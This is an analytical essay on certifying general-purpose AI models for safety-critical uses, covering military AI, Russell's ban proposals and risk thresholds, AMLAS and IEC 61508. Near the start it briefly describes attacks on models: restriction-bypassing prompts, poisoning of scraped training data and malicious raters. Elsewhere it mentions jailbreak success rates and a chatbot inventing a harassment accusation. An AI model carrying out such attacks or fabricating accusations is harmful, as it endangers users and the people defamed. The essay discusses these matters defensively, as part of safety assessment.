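Random testing is much less informative for a military system than for a pressure vessel's safety trip, because an enemy will try to make the military system fail. If a model fails on one input in a million, an attacker who finds that input can send it every time. Khlaaf and colleagues list several ways to attack a model. Attackers can write prompts that bypass its restrictions, or plant material on web pages that developers will later collect as training data. Contractors who rate a model's answers during training could give malicious ratings.

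Military and safety-critical systems normally have to be traceable, which means the supplier can document where every part came from. A company that trained its model on a large part of the web, with the help of many outside workers, can't do this. Khlaaf and colleagues consider a military-only model built without commercial sources, but note that it would still be inaccurate and that an enemy could still recover training data by studying its outputs. They conclude that it "may be impossible" to secure commercial models well enough for military deployment. The word "may" is justified, because several years of failed defences don't prove that nobody will ever find a good one. Jane Rathbun, the US Navy's chief information officer, has said that commercial models are "not recommended for operational use cases".

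Public debate about military AI tends to focus on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, given to a US Senate subcommittee in 2023, Russell reported that many AI researchers want a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill people. He suggested that the simplest rule would be to bar computers from controlling any device designed to inflict physical harm. He was thinking of civilian devices such as armed security cameras, but if the rule applied to armies, it would presumably cover every guided missile.

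Khlaaf and West worry more about systems that advise people. They describe how Israel's forces have used foundation models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, which then helped identify targets, even though such models perform poorly in Arabic. A ban on autonomous weapons wouldn't cover this use, because a person can order a strike based on a mistranslated phone call. Khlaaf and West add that errors accumulate when one model's output feeds the next. In a hypothetical chain of four stages, each right 95% of the time and with independent errors, the whole chain would be right only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴).

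Supporters of military AI argue that a country which waits for assurance will fall behind a rival that doesn't. Khlaaf and West answer that unreliable and insecure systems are themselves a military disadvantage. Whether that answer is enough depends on what the army would use instead. The alternative may be a tired analyst with a dictionary, who also makes mistakes. People make this comparison with human performance in every safety-critical field, and Khlaaf and West reject it for reasons given below.

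### No release until the maker shows safety

Russell would ban release because he thinks the provider should have to prove that a model is safe. In his testimony he named nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and sandwiches as risky products that governments regulate reasonably well. In each case the provider has to show that the product meets specified safety criteria before selling it. If an AI provider cannot do the same, Russell says "so be it" and would still ban the release.

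Russell can accept that nobody can certify a general-purpose model without seeing that as an objection to requiring certification. Similarly, a drug company isn't allowed to sell an untested drug just because the drug can't be tested.

The principle needs criteria, and Russell says the important ones don't exist. Nobody knows how to write a rule that would exclude only the systems that threaten human survival. Regulators also can't prescribe an approved design, as they do for standard nuclear plants. Russell said existing methods of training models to behave better let so much bad behavior through that, in the nuclear analogy, they "leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently".

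Russell instead proposed some basic requirements for every AI system, whatever its use. The system must not copy itself, break into other computers, defame real people, or help anyone make biological or chemical weapons. Its provider must also have an effective way to shut down the system and all its copies. Russell calls such requirements necessary but not sufficient for safety.

This list avoids part of the seven-step argument. An assessor under IEC 61508 needs to know what a system is for, but anyone can check whether a model has broken into a computer without knowing the model's purpose. "It must never do this" is a partial specification, and a single counterexample shows that a model fails it. But passing is very little evidence that a model is fit for a particular job, because a model that satisfies the whole list could still close the wrong valve.

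A developer who must prove in advance that a model will never defame anybody faces the same testing problem as before, because the operating conditions include every possible prompt. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told a conference in Singapore that the evidence from current AI testing is thin, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safety cannot wait for a ‘Chernobyl moment’, experts warn*. She wants evidence-gathering to continue after release. Russell, at the same event, wanted developers to be responsible for providing evidence of safety. The two positions are compatible, but someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough before a model first goes on sale.

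Russell told the senators that a provider should immediately withdraw any system that behaves unacceptably, and he counted defamation as unacceptable. In the same testimony, he described how ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment accusation against an American law professor. Read literally, his rule would have taken ChatGPT off the market in 2023, along with any rival that had ever done the same. Most legislators would probably prefer to allow some low rate of false accusations, but they would still have to choose a threshold.

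Russell's statements also differ on how much AI he would ban. The requirements in his testimony cover all AI systems, including small, weak models. A letter he signed in October 2025 called only for a ban on developing superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, until it could be done safely. That ban would still let people use today's AI for help with spreadsheets, so it is hardly open to the objection that it rules out too much.

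### Companies that say they cannot stop

Besides saying they can't prove safety, companies say they can't delay releasing their models. Russell imagines investors firing an executive who announces that the company will release nothing until it has solved the problem of control. Noema's *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* quotes this, along with his remark that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both said they would stop if everyone else did. Russell thinks they are signalling that governments should step in.

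Russell rejects investor pressure as an excuse for inaction. He says in The Straits Times' *AI ‘arms race’ risks human extinction, warns top computing expert* that it is a "total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private companies play Russian roulette with everyone on earth.

In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, Russell responded to Amodei's proposal to slow the pace of development by comparing simply slowing down to driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wants "a barrier across the track", which a developer may pass only after demonstrating the necessary safety properties. He added that Amodei does ask for such a barrier in his essay. In an earlier NDTV interview, where he is identified as president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, he said that nearly all the leading chief executives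 have admitted an enormous risk to humanity.

A regulator can keep a general-purpose model off the market, at least when one company controls access to it. Gilman, in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, recounts that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 three days after its release because tests had shown it was alarmingly good at cyberattacks. A couple of weeks later, Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the restrictions.

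Models that anyone can download are harder to stop. In his testimony, Russell called it essentially impossible to police the spread of software, and he suggested controlling hardware instead, since very few factories can make the most advanced chips. The hardware would run only programs known to be safe, whereas today's computers run any program not identified as malicious. Ideally, each program would carry a mathematical proof of its safety that the chip could check. Programmers have had a method for this, called proof-carrying code, since the 1990s, but few use it. Nobody knows how to write such a proof for a large language model, or even how to state in full what it should prove.

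### Russell's numerical limit

In an interview republished as *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), Russell starts from a tolerable meltdown risk of one in ten million a year for nuclear power. He argues that the limit for human extinction from AI must be stricter, somewhere between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He compares this with the chances that technology executives have given in public, such as 10% from Sundar Pichai of Google and 20% from Elon Musk.

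Russell concludes there that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". At a summit in New Delhi a few months later, he said the industry was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million", according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026). The two multiples differ, and neither follows directly from the figures given with it. Dividing 10% by one in 100 million gives ten million, and dividing 20% by one in a billion gives 200 million.

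Russell's multiples are rough, partly because the reactor limit is a yearly rate, while the executives estimated the risk over an unstated period. Spreading a 10% risk evenly over 20 years gives about 0.5% a year, which is 500,000 times Russell's looser limit and five million times his stricter one. If the executives' estimates are anywhere near right, no plausible correction brings the risk under the limit.

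The limit itself is more lenient than it sounds. Assuming that it is yearly, an extinction risk of one in 100 million gives each person a 10⁻⁸ chance of dying from AI that year, which happens to equal Starr's design target for nuclear power. That is the individual scale. On the societal scale, where the size of the disaster counts, extinction should face a much stricter limit than a meltdown. Russell told Gilman that Chernobyl cost about 4,000 lives. Extinction would cost some eight billion, or two million times as many. To keep the expected deaths equal, the limit for extinction would have to be

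10⁻⁷ ÷ (2 × 10⁶) = 5 × 10⁻¹⁴

per year, or one in 20 trillion. Russell asks only for a limit 10 to 100 times stricter than the one for meltdown.

The AI risk estimates are the weak side of the comparison. A reactor's risk estimate comes from failure records and an analysis of how its parts interact, whereas an executive's 10% is an opinion, as is the 60 or 70% that Russell says he has heard from engineers at AI companies. Sarah Erfani of the University of Melbourne, who sat on the same panel in New Delhi, told Mint that she did not expect catastrophe in the next five years. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) favour risk thresholds in principle because they directly define how much harm is too much. But they consider estimates of AI risk so unreliable that a threshold should inform release decisions, not determine them. For now, they want companies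 to rely mainly on capability thresholds, which define what a model must be able to do before extra safeguards apply.

Russell could reply that the burden of proof is on the developer, though this changes the argument. Nobody then needs to show that the risk is 10%. The developer has to show that it is below one in 100 million, and an unreliable estimate can't do that. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) imagines Boeing's head of safety telling passengers of a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft will end in catastrophe. Most passengers would get off without checking the calculation. The drawback of this reply is that the rule then excludes any model whose risk nobody can estimate to eight decimal places, and some of those models may be quite harmless.

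### Comparing models with people

Before Khlaaf and West's paper appeared, Jones complained that every charge against language models also applies to humans. This is the obvious objection to the paper. Nobody certifies surgeons or pilots to a safety integrity level (SIL), and if society lets them do dangerous work without one, it seems odd to refuse a model that does the same work better.

Khlaaf and West reject human performance as a threshold for several reasons. Starr and his successors never compared machines with people, because human labour couldn't substitute for the systems they studied. Khlaaf and West also argue that safety concerns the harm that arises while a system carries out its purpose, even if that purpose is to replace a worker. Finally, AI fails in ways that are "distinctly and unpredictably different" from how people fail.

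The historical reason is weak. It explains why the old literature contains no such comparison, but a person can do the hospital's dose checking, and will if the hospital rejects the model. The point about purpose is correct but incomplete, because someone choosing between two sources of harm will want to know which is larger.

Their point about different failures is much stronger. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a nurse misses one overdose in 50 and a language model misses one in 100. Two nurses who check independently will both miss only one in 2,500, but two copies of the same model have the same systematic faults and may both miss one in 100. Hospitals have built their routines around the mistakes people make, so a lower average error rate doesn't show that those routines will catch a model's mistakes.

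The same fact can also count in the model's favour. If the nurse and the model fail on unrelated cases, together they miss only one overdose in 5,000, which is better than either pair. Different failures are therefore a reason to distrust the model as a replacement, but also some reason to want it as a second check. Khlaaf and West don't distinguish between these two uses in their argument.

Another answer to Jones is that engineers already assume people are unreliable. An operator's mistake was one of the causes of excess pressure in the vessel, and the trip is there partly because the operator may not notice in time. The operator has no SIL because nobody relies on them to fail only once in 500 demands. A model could reasonably be held to a human standard if it did the operator's job with the certified trip still in place, but not if it replaced the trip. Driving is harder to classify because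 a seat belt and an airbag are often the only protection when a human driver makes a mistake.

### What a refusal costs

If the nurse's hospital prescribes 10,000 overdoses a year, then at the invented rates nurses alone would miss 200 of them. Nurses with the model as an independent second check would miss two. A regulator who rejects the model because it lacks a certificate would therefore leave 198 more patients a year exposed to an overdose. These cases are easy to overlook because nobody investigates an accident that a rejected device might have prevented.

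Supporters of the ban can reply that this calculation depends on the model's failure rate, which nobody has established, and that the benefit also shrinks if nurses come to trust the model and check less carefully. They can also cite Dobbe's advice to build something simpler. Where prescriptions are already in a structured database, an ordinary program can compare each dose with the hospital's maximum, and engineers know how to verify such a program. Banning the language model would then mean missing only the errors that it would catch and the program wouldn't. There might be many of these in messy handwritten notes, but perhaps none in a database.

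Koessler and colleagues say that any risk threshold depends on value judgements, including how to weigh harms against benefits and how much weight to give the cost of safety measures. Existing rules leave room for such judgements. In the British nuclear industry, according to their paper, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 10⁻⁴ per plant is unacceptable and one below 10⁻⁶ is broadly acceptable. Between those limits, as with the pressure vessel, the operator has to consider what further reductions would cost.

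Russell's ban on release has far larger stakes on both sides. He said in Singapore that "without safety, there are no benefits", because after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl the public would demand a shutdown and the money already spent would be lost. His prediction about the public's reaction is plausible, and it gives investors their own reason to want safety first. But the quoted claim is false as a general statement, since people benefited plenty from cars before seat belts.

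His own figures allow a rough test. In his testimony he valued the gain from general-purpose AI that could do everything people do at about $14 quadrillion in today's money. At a discount rate of 5%, a year's delay reduces this by some $670 trillion, several times the world's annual output. Releasing the system at once with a 10% chance of losing everything has an expected cost of $1.4 quadrillion. Counting only money, it would be worth waiting about two years to remove that risk, and much longer if lives are counted too. If the risk is one in 10,000, the same calculation justifies a delay of less than a day. So the dispute over the cost of waiting depends mostly on the risk estimates, which Koessler and colleagues don't trust.

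### Who keeps a model out of critical uses

Khlaaf, West and Dobbe would ban only critical uses, so the charge of proving too much, in its original form, does not apply to them. Someone would still have to apply the ban. Russell told the senators that in 2023 OpenAI itself suggested "avoiding high-stakes uses altogether". He objected that this puts the burden on users, many of whom have little interest in preventing risks to other people. Dobbe similarly argues that once developers know how a model malfunctions, the resulting harm is foreseeable, and they shouldn't rely on lay users to spot the errors.

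Regulators and safety managers already decide what equipment may go into a chemical plant or a hospital, so they can refuse a language model as they would an untested valve. They have no such control over a chatbot on somebody's own phone. The developer would have to restrict what the chatbot will answer to keep it out of critical uses.

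## Those who would certify one defined use at a time

Some safety engineers would leave the model itself uncertified and assess the whole system that contains it, in one stated use and setting. A hospital deciding whether to let a language model check doses has already defined a use, so an engineer can try to show that the model is good enough for that job. These engineers can agree with the seven-step argument that nobody can certify a general-purpose model, and reply that this matters less than it sounds because people always use a model for something in particular.

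In 2023, before her harsher papers on military AI, Khlaaf argued that a general-purpose model that many fields will use should have a separate risk assessment for each intended use, much as aviation regulators assess each aircraft design. She thought it would be unproductive, and contrary to established safety practice, to assume that engineers must first learn to evaluate such a model for every conceivable task.

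### Khlaaf's five categories

Khlaaf replaces the road types and weather of a driving ODD with five categories that would suit any kind of AI. The right-hand column illustrates them using the hospital's dose checker.

| Category | What the analyst records | For the dose checker |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | The field of use, such as law, finance or human health | Checking prescribed doses on certain wards |
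| Users and agents | Everyone involved, including people whose data the system uses and any human supervisor | The prescriber, the patient, the nurse who sees the warning |
| Vector | Where a hazard could enter: sensors, data, the model, other software, the interface | Smudged handwriting, an old drug list, a warning that is easy to miss |
| Protected characteristics | Age, race, disability, pregnancy and so on | Doses for children and pregnant patients |
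| Assets | Data, equipment, money and staff | Patient records |

The analyst first specifies the domain, then asks what hazards each combination could produce. Combining "age" with "data", for example, leads the analyst to ask whether the drug list gives a separate maximum for children. If it doesn't, the tool could approve a dose that is harmless to an adult but fatal to a toddler. An analyst with only the bare model would have no reason to think of this, because there would be no drug list and no patients.

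Khlaaf also wants the analyst to state the human supervisor's role. She lists correcting the system's errors and being accountable for them as separate roles. A nurse with thirty seconds per prescription, for example, may be accountable for errors she has no time to correct.

One of her examples is a neural network that classifies skin cancers. Its training images poorly represent some groups of patients, the trigger is its use on non-white skin, and the likely effect is that it misses a cancer or calls it benign. She rates this hazard 2B, which means "critical" severity and "probable" occurrence. A rating of 1B would be easy to defend, because a missed cancer can kill and death belongs in the "catastrophic" category. Engineers then propose mitigations, recalculate the rating, and repeat until no undesirable risk remains.

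The B, which is the likelihood level, is the weak part of that rating because Khlaaf's proposal does not cover how to estimate likelihood. An ODD therefore helps an analyst find failures and judge how bad they would be, but not estimate how often they will happen.

This fits her later work better than the difference in tone suggests. Defining a use makes it possible to assess a system, but the system may still fail the assessment. Choosing military targets is a fairly well-defined use, and she objects to commercial models there because nobody can trace their training data or stop an enemy from attacking them. Her 2023 method would produce similar findings for a system that did badly.

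### The same robot in two buildings

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes "upstream" safety, which concerns the model before anyone has chosen a use, from "downstream" safety, which is the assessment of a system in its actual setting. It uses a humanoid robot to show why the setting matters. In a care home, the robot works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers would limit the force it can apply and concentrate on the integrity of its control software. In a factory, the people at risk are probably maintenance staff, and the most important measure may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach.

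Neither measure works well in the other building. A resident who leans on the robot for support can't switch it off first, and a robot that can only push gently may be useless for lifting parts. Anyone certifying the robot alone would have to assume it will be used in one of the buildings, or require every precaution that either might need.

The tolerable failure rate changes with the setting too. McDermid and colleagues note that jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions) succeed in tens of percent of attempts in some tests, while a downstream engineer may need fewer than one unsafe failure in a million operations. They say that whether this gap matters depends on the use. Nurses have little reason to jailbreak a dose checker, so a poor score may be tolerable there, but the same score is more worrying for a public chatbot.

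To find hazards, engineers often use HAZOP, which gives them words for the ways something can deviate from its intended behaviour. McDermid and colleagues list omission, commission, "too much" and "other than". For the dose checker, omission is a missed overdose and commission is a warning about a correct dose. "Too much" could be so many warnings that nurses stop reading them, and "other than" could be a correct warning attached to the wrong patient. An engineer can write this list in a few minutes, but only because the tool has a defined intended use.

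The engineer can't yet work out which of these deviations a given language model is prone to. Model developers know about general weaknesses, such as poor performance when conditions differ from those in training. McDermid and colleagues want to connect these weaknesses to particular hazards, for instance by asking whether a car trained on French roads would misread German signs, but they say this still needs research.

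They would leave the decision about each use with the regulator for that sector. In Britain, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency would judge a model that plans ships' voyages. The agency has neither the legal powers nor the staff to consider risks outside shipping, so a national AI regulator would advise it and deal with dangers that affect several sectors.

### "Not a model property"

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more generally that, with few exceptions, nobody can meaningfully ask whether an AI is safe without specifying a context. Their best example is a phishing email, which is an ordinary email asking someone to open a link. The harmful part is the page behind the link, which the model has no access to. A model could refuse to write such emails only by also refusing to write legitimate ones, including honest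 marketing.

This example is about deliberate misuse, whereas functional safety is mostly about accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument applies less strongly to accidents, and they rely on other people's work for that part. The robot example is better evidence about accidents. Even for misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions to their argument, such as sexual images of children, which are wrong however they are used.

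Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that safety measures sometimes make sense in the model and sometimes in the system around it. Both views can be right, because it may be worth training a model to refuse certain requests even if nobody can then call the model safe.

The claim that safety belongs to whole systems doesn't settle whether general-purpose models should be allowed in critical uses. Dobbe also accepts it, and he concludes that many critical settings should avoid these models. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse should sit outside the model, such as in email scanners. An engineer who wants to assess one use at a time starts from the same premise, but still has to show that the particular system passes.

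### AMLAS, in the case of a stop sign

The most detailed method for certifying a learned component for one defined use comes from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a process for building a safety case alongside the component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through its six stages, using the example of a neural network that finds stop signs in a car's camera images.

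The first stage, scoping, starts with the car. Engineers decide how many stop signs it may miss in 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful driver, and estimate how many it will pass. Dividing one by the other gives the tolerable chance of missing a sign, much as the trip's target came from dividing two rates. The camera sees each sign in many frames, so the engineers then work out what the network must do in each frame. In the example it must:

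- detect a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames;
- report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames;
- place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

These figures make sense only for a network inside a particular car. At 30 frames a second, a false detection in 1% of frames would mean about one every three seconds, so a later component must wait for several frames to agree before braking. Agreement between frames is weaker evidence than it seems, because a branch that hides the sign in one frame probably hides it in the next.

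In the second stage, engineers turn these requirements into measures that suit machine learning. Paterson and colleagues choose mean average precision, a score that reflects missed signs, false signs and badly placed ones, and require at least 0.90. One score could hide a weakness in any of the three, so the developer must also show that a network that reaches 0.90 meets the original requirements. The network must keep that score in rain, fog, glare and poor light, and when a sign is damaged or partly hidden. The levels that Paterson and colleagues list for these conditions allow 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, so even one road sign involves a lot of work.

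The third stage concerns data. Nobody can write a rule that picks out every stop sign, so the training images partly serve as the specification. Engineers have to argue that the images are complete, accurately labelled, balanced between common and rare cases, and relevant to the roads where the car will drive. They keep separate images for the later checks.

The fourth stage is training, and a medical example best shows how a hazard can shape it. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), Habli, Hawkins and colleagues describe a model that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The treatment includes a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, and sudden changes in its dose can cause dangerously low blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat. The first version of the model recommended a large dose change in 35% of 2,160 cases, while clinicians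 had made a large change in 3% of the same cases.

The engineers then added a penalty to the formula that training tries to minimise:

λ × max(|V| − 0.75, 0),

where V is the change from the previous dose, in micrograms per kilogram per minute, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. A change of up to 0.75 costs nothing, and the cost grows with anything beyond that. They also gave the model the relative change in dose as an input. After retraining, it recommended large changes in 8% of cases.

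An assessor can follow this chain from a clinical hazard to a term in a formula, which recovers some of the traceability that learned models lack. But the resulting rate is still nearly three times the clinicians' rate, and a penalty only discourages large changes, so the hospital would need a limit outside the model to prevent them.

In the fifth stage, people who did not develop the network verify it with images it has not seen. To test it in fog, they can thicken the simulated fog until the score falls below 0.90, then compare that level with the worst fog the car should meet. Mathematical proof can also help verify small networks. Large language models are far bigger than the networks in many industrial products, and Paterson and colleagues say that proof methods don't yet scale even to those.

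The last stage is deployment. The car's computer may store the network's numbers less precisely than the developer's machine did, so engineers repeat the tests on the car's computer. They also monitor the system in use. Paterson and colleagues report that when clinicians used an AI tool for diagnosing prostate cancer, they found that it could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The design team had not identified this hazard, and its discovery reopened the hazard analysis from the first stage.

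### Using AMLAS with a language model

Paterson and colleagues say in a footnote that they are mainly concerned with conventional machine learning, not large language models. This is a serious limitation for anyone who hopes to make general-purpose models certifiable by defining their use. The third stage assumes that the developer can choose and justify the training data, but a hospital that buys access to a language model has probably never seen that data. It also can't retrain the model beyond whatever adjustment the supplier allows.

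The first two stages carry over well because they start with the use. Much of the fifth also carries over, because the hospital can draw test cases from its own records in the proportions in which they occur. Nobody could do that for a model with no stated use. As with the pressure trip, catching every one of about 1,500 randomly chosen overdoses would be enough to support a target of missing no more than one in 500. That evidence holds only while the model stays the same and future prescriptions resemble past ones. An assessor working to IEC 61508 would still ask how the design produces the result, and the hospital would have no good answer.

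### The BIG argument

Habli and colleagues try to fit general-purpose models into a safety case for a whole system. Their BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument starts with ethics and works down to the model.

The developer's top-level argument is that benefits and remaining risks fall fairly on the people affected. If one group would carry risk but get no benefit, the design has to change. A robot that helps disabled people dress at home, for example, may let a support team watch for trouble while its users are partly undressed. Somebody has to weigh safety against privacy, and Habli and colleagues want that decision recorded so that others can challenge it.

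The developer next claims that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its life, both within its intended setting and if it strays outside, and supports this by going through the hazards. One example is a satellite that looks for wildfires, which could miss a fire or send firefighters to one that doesn't exist. To control the first hazard, it must find 95% of active fires in the images it takes, locate them to within 200 metres and alert the emergency services within three hours. To control the second, it must raise no more false alarms than the average for an existing service, 52 a month. Comparison with the existing service provides a threshold where no regulator has set one, but it also accepts whatever level of error people already tolerate.

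The developer also has to find out how people actually work in the setting. According to Habli and colleagues, the standard procedure in intensive care says that nurses should have a written prescription before they give a drug, but in an emergency a doctor may give a verbal instruction and write the prescription later. A dose checker that reads prescriptions would then catch an overdose only after the patient had received it. If the hospital made the tool block any drug without a prescription, it could delay urgent treatment. Testing the tool on old prescriptions would not reveal either problem.

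The bottom level of the safety argument covers the model. For a model with one purpose, the developer uses AMLAS. For a general-purpose model, the argument relies on evaluations and on testers who try to make the model misbehave, and it addresses dangerous capabilities more than fitness for a job. A developer can link the specific and general parts of the argument. For example, if the dose checker looks up the hospital's drug list and gives a language model the relevant entry with each prescription, the justification for that arrangement could go in the part about the specific purpose. Habli and colleagues concede that research on safety arguments for the general part is at an early stage and has not yet faced independent scrutiny.

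Safety cases have a mixed record. Habli and colleagues trace them to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The regulator sets a goal and the developer argues that the system meets it, which suits a technology that changes faster than committees can write detailed rules. But safety cases can also become a paperwork exercise, as a review found after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. Critics say there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation, and Habli and colleagues accept that industries adopt them mostly because the approach looks sensible. The York methods produce arguments that an outsider can follow and challenge, but it is unknown whether the methods also reduce accidents.

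### Which uses have engineers assured?

Most of the worked cases involve narrow models. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg et al., 2022) presents an AMLAS safety case for a component that detects pedestrians so that a car can brake. This comes close to a safety function in the IEC 61508 sense, since the braking exists to prevent a collision. AMLAS calls for 34 pieces of evidence. Researchers have also applied the full AMLAS process to the wildfire detector.

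In medicine, the sepsis model and the prostate tool have stated purposes, but they only advise clinicians, so they fall outside the usual idea of a safety function. Bad advice can still kill patients. Paterson and colleagues describe the prostate tool as both in clinical use and undergoing clinical trials, which puts it further along than most.

A finished AMLAS case is the developer's safety argument, not a certificate, and an assessor or regulator still has to accept it. These cases show that engineers can write such an argument for a learned component in a defined use. This is evidence against the view that machine learning itself makes assurance impossible, but the cases show much less about language models.

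The International Organization for Standardization's ISO/PAS 8800 deals with safety and AI in road vehicles. It draws on AMLAS, and McDermid and colleagues group it with methods that extend established safety engineering and treat AI as one part of a system's lifecycle. Such a document is easiest to apply to a component with one job, such as finding pedestrians. Some newer cars are instead being designed around a general-purpose component called a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and language into driving actions. Its function is to drive, which is much harder to break down into requirements like the ones for stop signs.

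*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) addresses these designs, using a model called SimLingo. A safety case pattern is a template that a developer must fill in with evidence about a particular vehicle, so it comes well before any certificate. Habli and colleagues say that language models' tendency to produce plausible falsehoods is an open challenge for safety-critical uses, and that case studies of actual AI systems are urgently needed.

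Developers can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing a use with no safety function. Suppose a nuclear plant installs a language model only to search its maintenance documents. The model controls nothing, so it needs no SIL, and the plant's certified protection systems work as before. It can still do harm if it returns an outdated procedure and a technician follows it. Applying Khlaaf's categories would identify that hazard, and the plant could then make the tool link to the current approved document and require technicians to work from that. This may well be a sensible use of a language model, but it would not set a precedent for using one to shut down the reactor.

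### Giving up generality

One objection to certifying a single use at a time is that people value these models because they can do so many different tasks. A hospital that may use one only to compare doses with a list has paid for many capabilities it isn't allowed to use.

But the hospital still benefits from the model's generality when it builds the tool. Habli and colleagues define a general-purpose model as one whose makers had no particular final system in mind, and which others can usually adapt to a specific role with little modification. The hospital doesn't have to collect a million prescriptions and train a network from scratch. Its staff can also use the same model for letters and spreadsheets, since those uses need no certificate. The hospital does lose the ability to give the dose checker a new critical job without another assessment, but doing that would be reckless with any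 safety equipment.

The objection is stronger when it is about the amount of work. If a hospital wants 30 critical uses, it needs 30 hazard analyses. If each takes six months and the supplier replaces the model every six months, the hospital will finish each analysis just as the supplier replaces the model it covers. McDermid and colleagues acknowledge that most classical safety work is manual, which they consider unworkable at the scale and speed of general-purpose AI, and they want software to take over part of it. Until such software exists, hospitals would have to freeze model versions and limit themselves to the few uses that justify the work.

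Narrowing the use can also remove the reason to use a language model. If prescriptions are already in a database, for example, ordinary software can read them. The approach is most useful where the right answer is easy to specify but it is hard to write a program that produces it. With handwritten prescriptions, a person can easily check whether the tool read "5 mg" correctly, but nobody can write rules for every doctor's handwriting.

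Other uses are valuable because nobody knows in advance what they will involve. A doctor might want an assistant that can take any question about any patient, suggest a diagnosis and propose a treatment. A use defined as broadly as "clinical advice" covers so many patients, drugs and decisions that the hazard analysis is nearly as hard as it was for the bare model. Engineers could certify parts of that job, such as checking for drug interactions, but they don't yet have a way to certify the whole assistant.

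## Whether the model itself must carry the safety claim

The hospital and the carmaker both had to show that a learned component does its job well enough. Chemical plants often don't have to show this for the equipment that runs the process, because a separate device prevents an accident if that equipment fails. In the earlier pressure example, the trip had a SIL but the ordinary controller did not.

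If a language model could replace the ordinary controller on the same terms, an assessor could approve the plant without certifying the model. Requiring certification for every safety function would then not rule out general-purpose models, even in a plant where an accident could kill people.

### What an uncertified controller may claim

Because a SIL belongs to a safety function, engineers can decide what has to happen to prevent an accident before they choose the equipment. Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, gives the example of people crossing a busy road. The safety function is to keep pedestrians and moving traffic apart. Either signals that stop the cars or a footbridge could do this, but under the standard only the signals would need a SIL. Fowler treats drivers' efforts to avoid pedestrians as the ordinary control system, which may be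 enough on a quiet road.

An ordinary control system can stay outside the standard's requirements as long as engineers don't claim too low a rate of dangerous failure for it. Clause 7.5.2.5 of Part 1, which Fowler quotes, sets the limit at 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in eleven years of running. If engineers claim a lower rate for a single control function when they assess the plant's risk, they must treat the control system as safety-related and meet every requirement for the corresponding SIL. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from the British safety regulator, uses the same limit.

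The limit is also the highest hourly failure rate that SIL 1 allows, so the rule stops a plant owner from claiming SIL-level safety for a controller without doing the work that the SIL requires.

An IEC explanation from 2005, which Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System Have To* reprints, lists what engineers must do if they want to leave the control system outside:

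- allow for a dangerous failure rate above 10⁻⁵ per hour;
- show that the control system achieves the rate they allow for;
- identify every reasonably foreseeable way in which it could fail dangerously;
- keep it separate from, and independent of, all safety-related systems.

Identifying every dangerous failure of a language model is manageable if the model can affect the plant only through a few outputs. Without that limit, it looks impossible. If the model can only set two valves, engineers don't have to work out why it might set them wrongly. They can assume each valve is in its worst position at the worst moment and calculate what follows. They can't rely on this analysis if the model can also send commands over the plant's network.

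Some control systems can't use this exemption. Lundteigen (2026) points out in *Functional Safety* that control functions fall within functional safety if safety depends on them working continuously in normal operation, as in railway signalling and many machines.

Where the exemption is available, demanding a certificate for the model itself goes beyond what IEC 61508 requires of an ordinary controller today. The lack of a provision for class III algorithms in the draft third edition would also matter less, because the draft scope from BSI concerns safety-related systems, and a model outside those systems would presumably not need such a provision.

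### A reactor with a language model at the controls

Suppose a language model helps run a chemical reactor by adjusting its feed and cooling. A separate trip, with its own pressure sensor, safety controller and valve, shuts off the feed if the pressure gets too high. The owner can tolerate one rupture in 10,000 years, or 10⁻⁴ a year. This figure is invented, and for now the model is the only cause of excess pressure.

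The lowest rate that engineers can assume for the uncertified model is about 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so the number of times a year that the model causes a demand on the trip is

10⁻⁵ × 8,760 ≈ 0.088.

The largest tolerable probability that the trip fails on demand is then

10⁻⁴ ÷ 0.088 ≈ 0.0011,

or about 1.1 failures in 1,000 demands. This is at the strict end of SIL 2, with very little margin. If blocked pipes and operators' mistakes together caused more than one further demand every 80 years, the trip would need SIL 3.

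To make the trip cheaper, the owner could claim 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour for the model. The trip could then fail on 1.1 in 100 demands, so it would need only SIL 1. But this claim crosses the limit, so the model would also have to meet SIL 1. Its developer would again face all the problems of specification and traceability.

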